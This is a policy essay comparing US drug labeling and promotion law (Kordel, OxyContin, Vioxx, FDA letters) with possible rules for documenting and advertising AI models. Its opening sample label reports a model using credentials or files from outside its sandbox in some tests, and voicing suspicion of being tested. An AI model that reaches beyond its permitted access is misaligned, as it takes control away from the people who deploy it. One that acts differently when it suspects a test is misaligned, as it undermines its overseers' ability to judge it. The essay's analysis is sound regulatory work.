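| WARNING: MAY GO BEYOND ITS PERMISSIONS | In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the underlying model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios. Give it access only to what the task needs, and keep a log. |
| Major changes | The figure above was 39% for Mythos 5 (June 2026). The new model voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so its behavior in real use is harder to predict. |
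| Claimed use | Scientific research, including new analytical methods for difficult computations in physics. |
| Headline results | In the developer's testing, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are selected successes, not a success rate. |
| Other known failures | Poor scientific judgment: in tests on biological threats, the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Have an expert check claims of novelty. |
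| Warning for all models of this type | May guess when it does not know. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, guessed on 50% of the factual questions that it could not answer correctly (maximum effort, October 2026). Three models from other developers ranged from 4% to 59%. |

This summary fits on half a page and would change how a scientist reads the headline results. It also shows how much judgment goes into writing one. The 39 percent figure makes the current model look good, but a comparison with Fable 5.1, which customers were already using, would be better.

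The figures for guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

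The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and a hurried reader could easily take a rate of 59 percent to mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. But if a model knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, it gives about six wrong answers, while one that knows 40 and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives about seven. A label should therefore show the share of correct answers beside the guessing rate. It should also show the effort setting, since the four models did not all run at the same one.

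Fable 5.2 is not one of these four models, so the example applies the warning about guessing to the whole type of model. The FDA did much the same when it put the suicide warning on every antidepressant, including those with no trial evidence of their own. For AI this should be temporary, because a developer can quickly test its model's factual knowledge and replace the general warning with the model's own figure.

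### Who chooses the warning, and when it changes

Someone has to decide which failure to list first. The example starts with the model's use of resources outside its sandbox, because an AI agent with access to a company's systems can do a lot of damage quickly. A scientist might care more about poor judgment, and a member of the public about guessing. The FDA decides for drugs, but AI developers currently decide for themselves, and they have an incentive to choose a failure that their rivals share or that the new version has partly fixed.

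A regulator would be more independent, but would need to understand each new model within days of its release. It could instead set criteria in advance, such as listing first the failure that could do the most serious harm in a use the developer promotes. An outside evaluator could then check the developer's choice. The regulator could also require every developer to report a few figures, including the guessing rate, so that none could leave out an embarrassing one. Someone would still have to weigh a rare disaster against a common nuisance, and a required warning that experts dispute could be struck down in court.

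People will probably stop noticing a warning that appears on every model. The regulator should therefore reserve the top of the documentation for failures that distinguish one model from another or call for a particular precaution. General facts, such as that language models make mistakes, can go further down.

Frequent model releases are a harder problem. A major change stays in the Highlights section of a drug's label for at least a year, but at its 2026 pace Anthropic would release about five new versions of Fable in that time. Results from an earlier version describe a different model, so each figure needs a version number and a date. Developers could rerun quick automated tests for every release and mark the results of slower tests "not retested since version 5.1". They would also have to update the page when they change a model without renaming it, or the page would describe a product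 customers no longer have.

If a regulator had to approve each revision in advance, the page would always be out of date. A rule could instead let AI developers add or strengthen a warning immediately, as drug companies already can with some warnings, but require new test results before they weaken or remove one.

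## Keeping promotion out of documentation

A half-page summary of a model's failures would be little use if the developer could write it like an advertisement or contradict it in the launch post. Drug law has rules against both. Prescribing information must be "neither promotional in tone nor false or misleading in any particular" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*. The company can't hint at a use it lacks adequate evidence for, and it must identify any conclusion that rests on animal data. It must also update the label when new information makes it inaccurate.

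The rule against promotional tone covers more than the rule against false claims, because a phrase like "a long-awaited breakthrough" may be accurate and still be promotional. The FDA can enforce the tone rule because its reviewers read the label before approving it. A regulator without that step would have to argue about tone after publication. Anthropic's claim in June that its model was better aligned than its rivals', for example, reports a test result but also promotes the model. A workable rule for AI would probably restrict content instead of tone, by banning customer comments, superlatives without a named test, and comparisons with rivals unless the test conditions appear beside them.

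Once the FDA approves a drug's label, it checks the company's promotion against it. This works only if companies can't avoid the check by putting their claims in another document or making them before a label exists.

### What counts as labeling

In the 1940s a health food lecturer named Kordel sold his own mixtures of vitamins, minerals and herbs through shops. He also supplied pamphlets about what the products did, sometimes in separate shipments. A court convicted him on 20 counts of misbranding and fined him $200 on each. The 1938 act defined labeling as text on a product or its container, or text "accompanying" it. Kordel argued that pamphlets sent separately did not accompany the products.

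Kordel lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1948 (*Kordel v. United States*). Justice William Douglas wrote that one thing accompanies another when it supplements or explains it, as a congressional committee report accompanies a bill. The pamphlets were the only place where buyers could learn how to use the products. They counted as labeling even though some had a price on them. Four justices dissented because Kordel had shipped some of the literature at a different time from the drugs, in one case 18 months later, but they accepted the majority's definition of labeling.

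The definition of labeling has limits. According to LexPlug's *United States v. 24 Bottles*, a summary of a later case, an appeals court held that two books on folk medicine were not labeling for the vinegar and honey that a shop sold beside them. The court found no evidence that the seller had promoted the books and the product together.

An AI model has no package, so buyers learn about it almost entirely from web pages. By Douglas's reasoning, the launch post, the product page and the system card would all be labeling, whatever the developer called them. Mowshowitz's commentary on a system card would count as labeling only if the developer used it to sell the model.

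The same system card may be safety evidence for a government, a scientific report for researchers and sales material for a bank choosing a model. Sorting documents by purpose would therefore fail, and an exemption for "research" would encourage developers to move their claims into research reports. A better approach would be to split the card into a short reference document, with strict rules on tone and content, and a long technical report that supports it.

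### Unapproved uses

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an off-label use, but the company may not promote it for that use. The FDA can treat such promotion as evidence that the company intends a new use. The drug has neither approval nor adequate directions for that use, so it is misbranded. The FDA defends the ban mainly by arguing that evidence for one use guarantees nothing about another, and that companies would have less reason to run trials if they could promote new uses without them. The ban has led to prosecutions, and companies have challenged it on free-speech grounds.

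Doctors whose patients have run out of approved treatments want to know about unapproved uses of drugs. FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) describes how a company can send them published studies without the FDA treating this alone as evidence of a new intended use. The studies must be sound, and journal articles must be unaltered and from independent, peer-reviewed publications. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, name any authors it employed or paid, and cite sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion.

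The company should also keep this material on a separate web page, with no direct link from pages that promote the drug. If it writes its own presentation of a study, it should leave out celebrity endorsements, jingles and irrelevant emotional appeals (the FDA's examples include a picture of a basket of puppies). The FDA lists the guidance as final but "not for current implementation", because the White House budget office has not yet decided on the guidance's paperwork requirements.

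No agency approves uses for AI models, so nothing is strictly off-label. The nearest equivalent is a use that a developer advertises but leaves out of its reference document. The developer could correct this by adding the use and the test results, without needing permission. This is much weaker than the drug rule, but it would give developers a reason to test before advertising. The advice against links should apply only to exploratory results about uses the document doesn't cover. Launch posts should link to the document itself.

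### Previews of unreleased models

A company testing a new drug may not "represent in a promotional context" that the drug is safe or effective. The regulation, 21 CFR 312.7, still allows the company to exchange scientific information, including through the general press. In August 2026 the FDA sent an untitled letter to Alar Pharmaceuticals about its exhibit at a psychiatrists' conference, which promoted a slow-release form of ketamine for depression. The claims included "No abuse signals", but Alar's brochure appeared to indicate that the drug had been through only Phase 1 trials, the earliest stage of testing in people. The booth was near others for approved drugs, and the display did not say that Alar's drug was unapproved.

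Wicks, Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *OPDP's Latest Reminder on Preapproval Promotion*, note that this was the FDA's first letter of its kind since February 2022. They also warn companies that adding clinical information to a sales display does not necessarily make it scientific exchange. Adding charts to an AI model's launch post does not necessarily make it scientific exchange either.

AI developers often announce models that nobody outside the company can use yet. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model with a score of 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. After OpenAI released o3 four months later, the nonprofit that runs the test reported that this was a different model from the one it had tested in December. The released version scored 53 percent at medium effort. The two scores are not directly comparable because the preview used far more computing power. Still,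 a reader of the first announcement could not have known how different the product would be.

Banning previews would make little sense for AI, because the drug rule exists to stop companies from selling a product before approval, and AI models don't need approval. A narrower rule would address most of the problem by requiring developers to label previews as previews, state the version and effort setting behind each score, and publish new scores for the version they release.

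Drug law is also more lenient about what companies tell expert buyers. Cooley's *What Can You Tell Payors Preapproval?* (2026) explains that companies may give insurers and similar bodies certain information about unapproved products, a policy Congress has since written into the statute. The Federal Register (2026) describes this audience as having expertise in health care economics. Similarly, rules for AI developers could be looser for briefing a large customer on an unreleased model than for posting about it publicly.

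### Benchmark tables and executives' posts

Developers choose which rivals to include in a benchmark table. For drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Drugs; misleading statements* (2013) treats a false or misleading statement about another company's product as misbranding. The FDA's 2018 guidance on promotion allows comparisons based on head-to-head studies of drugs approved for the same disease, but it does not require a company to pick its strongest competitor. An AI rule could go a little further by requiring the developer to write down how it chose rivals. A criterion such as "the best-scoring available model from each of four named companies, as of November 1" would prevent the developer from dropping a rival after seeing the results. The launch post would have to use the same comparison as the document.

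Executives' posts are harder to judge because they mix opinions with claims. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, and that it would not do especially well on benchmarks. Neither remark would be much of a concern, since the first is a personal impression and the second is a checkable statement that lowers buyers' expectations. But an executive who posts that a model "does the work of a junior lawyer" has made a claim on the company's behalf, as Cruise's chief executive did with "the human out of the loop".

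The FDA's 2025 guidance advises companies not to discuss unapproved uses on platforms where posts are too short to fit the disclosures. Companies may still post a link there, without naming the product. These limits would be excessive for ordinary AI announcements, where a link to the reference document should be enough.

A regulator also needs to know what a company has published. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Other postmarketing reports* (2021), a drug company must send the FDA each advertisement or brochure when it first uses it, with Form FDA 2253 and a copy of the current label. This gives the FDA a record of the material but no power to block it beforehand. In September 2025, the FDA reprimanded PharmaTher over a web page that had never been submitted, as Wicks and colleagues recount. The Code's *Promotional materials* is stricter for certain biological products. Before approval,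 their makers must submit the promotional material they plan to use in the first 120 days after approval. They must submit later material at least 30 days before using it.

Requiring a month's notice would heavily burden AI developers, who release new models often. Filing at first use would take little effort, particularly if developers could deposit web pages and executives' posts automatically in a public archive. Filing would also preserve the original wording of pages that companies later edit. It would still miss some promotion, as the FDA's experience with Alar suggests, since the agency learned of the company's booth because one of its staff walked past it.

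### Warnings that also advertise

Some critics say developers advertise a model's power by describing its dangers. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI argued the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

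The charge that risk disclosures serve as promotion is more plausible for AI than for drugs. Nausea doesn't help sell a pill, but a model's most alarming ability may also be its most useful. When a security company reads in a launch post that a model could help attackers, it will infer that the model could also find flaws in the company's own software.

Developers can fairly answer that governments and companies need warning of a dangerous ability to prepare for it, and that outsiders can't challenge a risk assessment they haven't seen. A developer that kept quiet would deserve more criticism than one that gained some publicity from disclosing the danger. Some disclosures are also bad for business, such as Anthropic's admissions in June about overcautious filters and worse answers to users who talk about suicide.

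A warning about a model can serve the public and the company at the same time, so a regulator would do better to check the evidence and ignore the motive. A developer that says its model "can find serious flaws in widely used software" should have to support that claim, whether it appears as a warning or as a selling point. The developer could still publish an urgent warning immediately and add the evidence to the reference document afterward.

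### One reference document per model version

In the simplest version of the drug system that could work for AI, the developer publishes one dated reference document for each model version, no later than launch. Everything it then says to sell that version must be consistent with the document. Later editions get their own dates, and the old ones stay online. Anthropic already does something like this when it records corrections to a system card in a public changelog.

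The FDA's 2018 guidance defines "consistent" with a three-question test. Promotion that contains information not on the label is inconsistent if it fails any of the three.

| The FDA's question | The same question for an AI model | A launch claim that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it conflict with the label on the disease, patients, dose or limits of use? | Does it conflict with the document on the task, users, version, settings or limits? | The post gives a score for the free version that the document reports only for the most expensive setting |
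| Would following it increase the risk of harm beyond what the label reflects? | Would following it create risks that the document does not describe? | The post shows the model working overnight with full access to a company's systems, but the document covers only supervised use |
| Does the label tell people enough to use the drug safely and effectively in this way? | Does the document tell people enough to use the model in this way? | The post recommends a cheap, low-effort setting for checking contracts, but the document has no results at that setting |

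A ban on contradictions would not be enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a company suggests that vets can switch dogs with arthritis straight from Drug A to its own Drug B. Drug B's label doesn't mention switching, so the promotion doesn't contradict it. But dogs need a break between the two drugs to avoid a dangerous interaction, so the promotion fails the second and third questions.

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 would have failed the first question, because the rating it included was for a different version of the model from the one people could download.

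The main weakness of requiring promotional claims to be consistent with the documentation is that the developer would write both. A false claim would pass if the document contained the same falsehood, and a vague document would be consistent with almost anything. The rule therefore depends on minimum contents for the document and a separate requirement for evidence. The rule also would not have helped with Simula's complaint about Anthropic, since the reassuring headline was in the system card itself.

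### Three difficult claims

Suppose a developer's document reports how well a model writes code in Python, and the developer later finds that the model is just as good in Rust, another programming language. The FDA allows drug companies to make many claims like this, which are true but absent from the drug's label. For example, a company with a drug approved on 24 weeks of data may report that the benefit lasted 18 months. But if the FDA has approved a drug only for severe asthma, the company may not promote it for mild asthma. By analogy, the Rust claim would be consistent with the document because it adds detail about a use already covered there, but a claim that the model can diagnose illness would not be.

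Many cases would be less clear, such as a model tested on one-hour tasks and advertised for week-long projects. Unlike drug companies, AI developers can easily resolve such cases by revising the document the same day. A sensible rule would require an entry for every new use and every headline number, and apply the consistency test to smaller details.

A third party's result can become promotion when a developer cites it. Stripe's report that Fable 5 reworked its codebase in a day would have been Stripe's own statement if only Stripe had published it. Anthropic cited it in a launch post, which made it part of the sales material, much like Kordel's pamphlets. Under a reference-document rule, Anthropic would have to describe the job in the document, including how much help Stripe's engineers gave and whether Stripe received anything in return. Anthropic would need separate support for its own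 estimate of how long a team would have taken. A developer that reposts only flattering results should also have to mention well-conducted tests that found the opposite, as the FDA advises for studies of unapproved uses.

An academic paper by the developer's staff should stay outside the rule as long as the company doesn't use it to sell the model. The FDA takes this approach to company scientists who speak in the planned sessions of a medical conference, but it treats the same findings differently in the exhibit hall. If a launch post cites the paper, the developer should name the authors it employs and state which version of the model they tested. Naming those authors matters because a review of 48 papers on drug and device research, cited by the FDA, found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached more favorable results and conclusions than others.

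If a developer publishes a report on its own website on launch day, it should have to treat the report's claims like those in the launch post, even if the report has an abstract and a bibliography. No independent editor chose the report, no outside reviewer had to approve it, and the company decided when it would appear.

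## How rules on drug claims have been enforced

Drug companies have broken these rules many times, and the FDA has usually responded with a letter asking them to stop. The largest penalties came from the Justice Department, sometimes after an employee had sued the company on the government's behalf.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

FDA reviewers who find a misleading advertisement can send an untitled letter or, for a more serious violation, a warning letter. *Prescription Drugs* (Crosse, 2008), presented to Congress by its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains the difference. In both letters, the FDA asks the company to stop using the material and anything with similar claims, but does not impose a fine. In a warning letter, the FDA also asks the company to issue new advertisements correcting the misleading impression, and may take the company to court if it does not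 comply.

| Action | Who starts it | What it can cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Untitled letter | The FDA | Withdrawing the material |
| Warning letter | The FDA | Withdrawing the material and paying for corrections |
| Injunction | The Justice Department, for the FDA | A court order to stop, with penalties for disobeying it |
| Misbranding prosecution | The Justice Department | Criminal fines and forfeited revenue; executives can go to prison |
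| False Claims Act suit | The Justice Department or a whistleblower | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

Prosecutors can bring charges without the FDA first sending a warning letter. Misbranding is a misdemeanor even if nobody meant to deceive, and a felony if someone did. For the misdemeanor, courts can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent the misbranding, even without proof that the executive knew about it.

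The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the government. It matters for drugs because Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, pay for so many prescriptions. Medicaid generally covers a drug only for approved uses and for others that certain reference works support. If a company's promotion leads doctors to prescribe the drug for anything else, the company may have caused false claims for payment. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. A convicted company can also lose the right to sell to these programs. Companies have a strong reason to settle because that loss would cost most of them more than any fine.

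### Letter counts since the 1990s

The FDA sent far fewer letters about drug promotion in 2024 than in the late 1990s. The figures below for 1998 to 2002 come from the blog Eye on FDA, which labels them warning letters. They seem to include untitled letters too, since the blog's total of 19 for 2007 is close to the 20 warning and untitled letters in FDA's *CDER 2007 Update*. The later figures come from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), RAPS's *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2018*, Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) and Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

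| Period | Letters of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 156 |
| 2001 | 64 |
| 2002 | 28 |
| 2007 | 20 |
| 2010 | More than 50 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| July to September 2025 | More than 100 |

When the FDA announced its 2025 campaign, it wrote that it had once sent more than a hundred warning letters a year, but only one in 2023 and none in 2024. This comparison exaggerates a real decline. The older total appears to include untitled letters, while the newer totals exclude the four from 2023 and the five from 2024 listed on the FDA's *Untitled Letters* page.

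Part of the decline resulted from the FDA's decision in 2002 to have its lawyers review every draft letter. According to Crosse, the average time to issue a letter about consumer advertising rose from two weeks to four months, and later to more than five. The FDA sent 15 to 25 of these letters a year before the change and two in 2007. Faegre Drinker suggests possible reasons for the more recent decline, including the pandemic, the move of promotion online and First Amendment concerns.

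The letters also arrived late. In 2004 and 2005 the FDA sent them an average of eight months after the material first appeared. By then, companies had stopped using more than half of the advertisements. Some companies later repeated similar claims. The FDA criticized consumer advertising for 89 drugs between 1997 and 2005, and it sent more than one letter about 25 of them.

Companies had to submit their advertisements, but the FDA could not read them all. It received about 21,000 pieces of consumer material in 2007, and in May 2008 the group responsible for reviewing such material had seven reviewers. That is about 12 pieces per reviewer per working day, and the reviewers spent most of their time on drafts that companies had submitted voluntarily. The FDA did not track which pieces it had reviewed. A public archive of AI launch posts would have the same problem if nobody had time to check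 them. Software can now do some of this reading, and in 2025 the FDA reported that it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements.

### The campaign that began in September 2025

On September 9, 2025, the day of President Trump's memorandum on drug advertising, the FDA announced that it was sending thousands of general warnings to drug companies and roughly 100 letters about particular advertisements. Levy and Wicks (2025), in *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*, counted 40 untitled letters and 35 warning letters on the agency's website a week later.

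The Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), a trade group for television companies, counts 296 letters from that day to September 30, 2026. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 212 of them were warning letters and that 98 percent of these concerned digital material, mostly websites for branded products.

Subtracting the warning letters from VAB's total leaves 84 letters, which is close to the count from other sources. The FDA's page lists about 55 untitled letters from September 2025, and Covington found four more in the last quarter of that year. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, report 21 more in 2026 by late July, which brings the total to about 80.

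The FDA's drug promotion office posted no warning letters in the last quarter of 2025 or the second quarter of 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026). Many of the 212 warning letters therefore probably came from other parts of the agency. Covington found that the letters of September 2025 went mainly to sellers of obesity drugs, including compounded versions, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA has not approved. JD Supra's *FDA pushes for broader powers to curb misleading direct-to-consumer drug advertising* cites another 30 warnings to telehealth companies about such products in March 2026. These companies sell through websites, so the 98 percent figure mostly reflects which sellers the FDA pursued. It is weak evidence that television advertisements are more honest than digital ones, a conclusion that would suit VAB's members.

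Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print*, an article by three lawyers, summarizes the FDA's complaints in 2026 as missing or minimized risks, overly broad claims of benefit, and missing limits on use. The agency often accepted that an advertisement contained the correct information but still found the overall impression misleading. In July it objected to a video suggesting that patients could use an inhaled antibiotic "in the car" or "anywhere", because the approved instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions. It also objected to emails telling doctors that a drug was for "RSV disease", although the FDA had approved it only to prevent RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract, even though the emails also included the full approved use.

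Levy and Koblitz, who write for a blog on FDA law, call these two letters "filler" and note that the inhaler video had apparently been in use since 2022. The complaints in the letters are minor compared with the OxyContin case, but they show how strictly a regulator can apply the net impression standard. An AI developer under the same standard could not rely on a system card to correct a misleading launch post.

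The FDA also holds companies responsible for what their executives post. In May 2025, before the campaign, it sent Sprout Pharmaceuticals a warning letter about a social media post in which the chief executive called the company's drug Addyi "the Sex Pill for Women". The post mentioned no risks, and Sprout had not submitted it to the FDA. The FDA had also sent Sprout a warning letter in 2020 about a similar presentation.

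There is little evidence that the campaign made advertising more accurate. VAB found that commercials of 45 seconds or more rose from 68 to 80 percent of the total in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, but Rijo points out that most of the increase came before the FDA acted. Longer commercials leave more time to describe risks, but companies can also fill that time with more promotion. An earlier VAB report, described in PPC Land's *Pharma TV spend jumps 53% after FDA crackdown on deceptive drug ads*, found that television spending rose sharply in the six months after the FDA acted. Neither report measured accuracy, and some of their spending figures conflict.

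### OxyContin and the approved label

Purdue began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Its FDA-approved label stated that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". In the *Agreed Statement of Facts* filed with its guilty plea in a Virginia federal court, Purdue admitted that it had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. An FDA medical reviewer had concluded that the drug was as good as ordinary oxycodone and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

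Purdue supervisors nevertheless told sales staff to use the label sentence to promote the drug. Some of the staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids and could help them "weed out" addicts. Purdue's own study had shown that crushing a tablet and stirring it in water could extract about 68 percent of its oxycodone.

Comparing promotion with an approved text works badly if the text contains an unsupported claim. The word "believed" made the label sentence sound cautious, but sales staff could leave it out. An AI developer could likewise write "we believe these safeguards make misuse less likely" in a system card and drop "we believe" when promoting the model, and it would not need a regulator to approve the original sentence.

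The FDA did stop one claim in advance. In 1995 Purdue asked it to comment on launch material stating that OxyContin gave "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA suggested showing both drugs on the graph so readers could judge the claim, but Purdue deleted it instead. Three years later, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught the same idea to the company's district sales managers, using a graph that did not show the trial data. Purdue later let some new sales staff draw their own versions of the graph during training. Reviewing brochures did not let the FDA check what sales staff told doctors.

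In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding, and three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding. The company agreed to pay $600 million, which Judge James Jones broke down in *Opinion and Order*. The criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum. The rest included $276.1 million in forfeited money, $160 million for federal and state governments' civil claims, and at least $130 million for private claims. The executives paid another $34.5 million and avoided prison, although Jones said it was a close question whether they should.

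Prosecutors expected the executives' convictions to be a strong deterrent, but OxyContin had brought in about $2.8 billion during the years covered by the case. In 2020 a related company, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to three more federal felonies, for conduct that began the year of the first plea.

### Vioxx and the two-year delay

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

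In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down heart attacks seen in a trial of its drug Vioxx. The FDA could not yet order a company to add a warning, so the trial results did not reach the label until April 2002, after long negotiations. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then doctors had prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026), and Merck had been spending more than $100 million a year on advertising it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety changes to labels.

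Promotion that matches the label can still mislead if the label is out of date. Most AI models would be obsolete before a two-year negotiation ended, so a rule for AI documentation would need a deadline, perhaps of a few days, for adding serious new findings. The developer could include its own interpretation, as Merck wanted to, but could not delay adding the findings until everyone agreed on their cause.

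### Neurontin and the paid whistleblower

The FDA approved Neurontin in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. In 1996 David Franklin, a biologist, took a job with the Warner-Lambert division that sold it, and left within months. He then sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that the company used scientific staff like him to promote the drug to doctors for unapproved uses, including pain, migraine and bipolar disorder. One study had found that a placebo worked at least as well as Neurontin for bipolar disorder.

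Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, pleaded guilty in 2004 and agreed to pay $430 million. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Much of the illegal promotion took place in conversations and at meetings, so an outsider reading the company's brochures could have missed it. Franklin had witnessed it, and the prospect of a reward gave him and his lawyers a reason to pursue a case that took eight years.

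### GSK and the dispute over deterrence

In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in what was then the largest health care fraud settlement in US history. The company pleaded guilty to misbranding two antidepressants, Paxil and Wellbutrin. It had promoted Paxil for children and teenagers, for whom the FDA had never approved it, and Wellbutrin for weight loss and other unapproved uses. The company also admitted failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the FDA.

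Critics doubted that the $3 billion penalty would deter anyone, because it was only about a tenth of the three drugs' sales in the years the case covered, which press reports put at about $28 billion. But GSK would have made many of those sales without the illegal promotion, so it is better to compare the penalty with the extra profit from that promotion, which nobody outside the company could calculate. If the promotion had produced a fifth of the sales, it would have brought in $5.6 billion before costs, and GSK could have profited even if it had known it would be caught. If it had produced a twentieth, GSK would have lost money, because the penalty would have exceeded the $1.4 billion in added sales.

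The settlement also had terms that did not depend on this calculation. GSK had to change how it paid its sales staff, and could recover bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct. These terms may deter individuals better than a fine that shareholders pay. Still, penalties have not stopped repeat offenses. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 over its promotion of several other drugs, five years after the Neurontin settlement. Repeat offenses show that large companies sometimes treated the risk as acceptable. They don't prove that penalties have no effect, because no one knows how many companies obeyed the law out of fear of them.

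### Public Citizen's case against relying on enforcement

In July 2026 Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban prescription drug advertising to consumers, arguing that better enforcement could not remedy the harm. The FDA accepted the petition for filing in August, which Myrill (2026), an FDA official, described as a purely procedural step.

Part of the argument is that a misleading advertisement may run for months or years before the agency sends a letter. Public Citizen adds that the agency cannot monitor every social media post, particularly if companies use AI to write a different message for each person. Crosse's 2008 figures support the complaint about delays, and online advertising has since made the agency's job harder.

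Public Citizen also argues that even perfect enforcement would not prevent all harm, because advertisements that break no rule can still appeal to emotion and lead patients to request drugs they may not need. In the research it cites, doctors granted 39 to 77 percent of patients' requests for a specific drug, though they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate. Of 97 advertisements in one study, only a quarter gave numbers for a drug's benefits and none did for its risks.

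Most people who saw the drug facts box for a statin understood how much the drug lowers risk, so Public Citizen overstates its case in claiming that the public can't assess such numbers. But its wider point is sound, because a rule against misleading claims does not stop accurate advertising from persuading people to buy things they don't need, and the same would be true of AI. A ban would be much harder to justify for AI, though, because drug buyers can get approved information from a doctor or a label, while AI buyers depend on what developers publish.

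### What enforcement relied on, and what exists for AI

Regulators and prosecutors had five advantages in the drug cases that they mostly lack for AI.

| Advantage in drug cases | Does it exist for AI? |
|---|---|
| An approved text to compare claims with | No. |
| Compulsory submission of promotional material | No, although most of the material is public. |
| Reports of harm | Partly. Some new laws require developers to report certain serious incidents, but not ordinary failures. |
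| Paid whistleblowers | Partly. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people who report that a company misled investors, but there is no general reward for reporting that it misled customers. |
| A government that buys the product | Partly. Agencies buy AI, but no public program pays for most other customers' use. |

Without an approved text, a regulator has to gather the evidence for each case itself, as the FTC does when it accuses an AI company of deception. A dated reference document for each model version would make it easier to identify claims that contradict it, but the OxyContin case shows that someone must also check whether the document is accurate.

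Reports of individual harms are a poor way to detect an increase in a problem that is already common. Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, but heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. Controlled trials were needed to show that Vioxx raised the risk. Similarly, a customer who finds a bug in AI-written code cannot tell from that one bug whether the model makes more errors than its developer claimed.

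The False Claims Act would be weaker for AI than for drugs because its damages are three times what the government lost. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, so damages on those deals would be too small to deter false claims. Several developers also received military contracts that year with ceilings of $200 million each, and a developer that lied to win one could face a serious claim. But most people who rely on a launch post are private customers, and the act does not cover their losses.

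Outsiders can check many claims about AI models more easily than claims about drugs. A doctor could not tell from a few patients whether OxyContin was less addictive, but a customer can try a coding model on its own work in an afternoon, and a rival can rerun a public benchmark. Outsiders can't see the 29 benchmark runs a developer chose not to publish, or an internal estimate that differs from the public one, but an employee can, so rewarding whistleblowers would probably add more than any other tool on the list. A legislature would have to fund the rewards differently, for example from penalties based on the model's revenue, because the government would often have no loss to triple.

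## How law against deception applies to AI claims

An AI developer that misleads buyers may already be breaking the law, even though no agency approves its documentation. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in almost every industry, states have similar laws, and investors can sue companies that lied to them. Regulators first used these laws mainly against small sellers that had published simple claims about accuracy. In 2026 they began bringing cases against the largest developers, but so far these are only allegations.

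### The three parts of the test

The FTC calls a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled or that the seller intended to mislead. In practice, it counts businesses and schools as consumers.

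Materiality is rarely hard to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies advertise what they think buyers care about. It usually presumes the same of information about safety or how well a product works. It also presumes that an omitted fact is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need it to evaluate the product. A headline benchmark score would easily count as material.

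A seller that first attracts a buyer through deception may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying, for example from a system card. But the FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Chatbot subscriptions only partly fit that description, because a subscriber can tell within a week whether a chatbot writes well, but not how often it invents a source.

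### What the FTC can demand and order

The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers (FTC, 2025). It could use one to ask a developer how many times it ran a benchmark before publishing a score.

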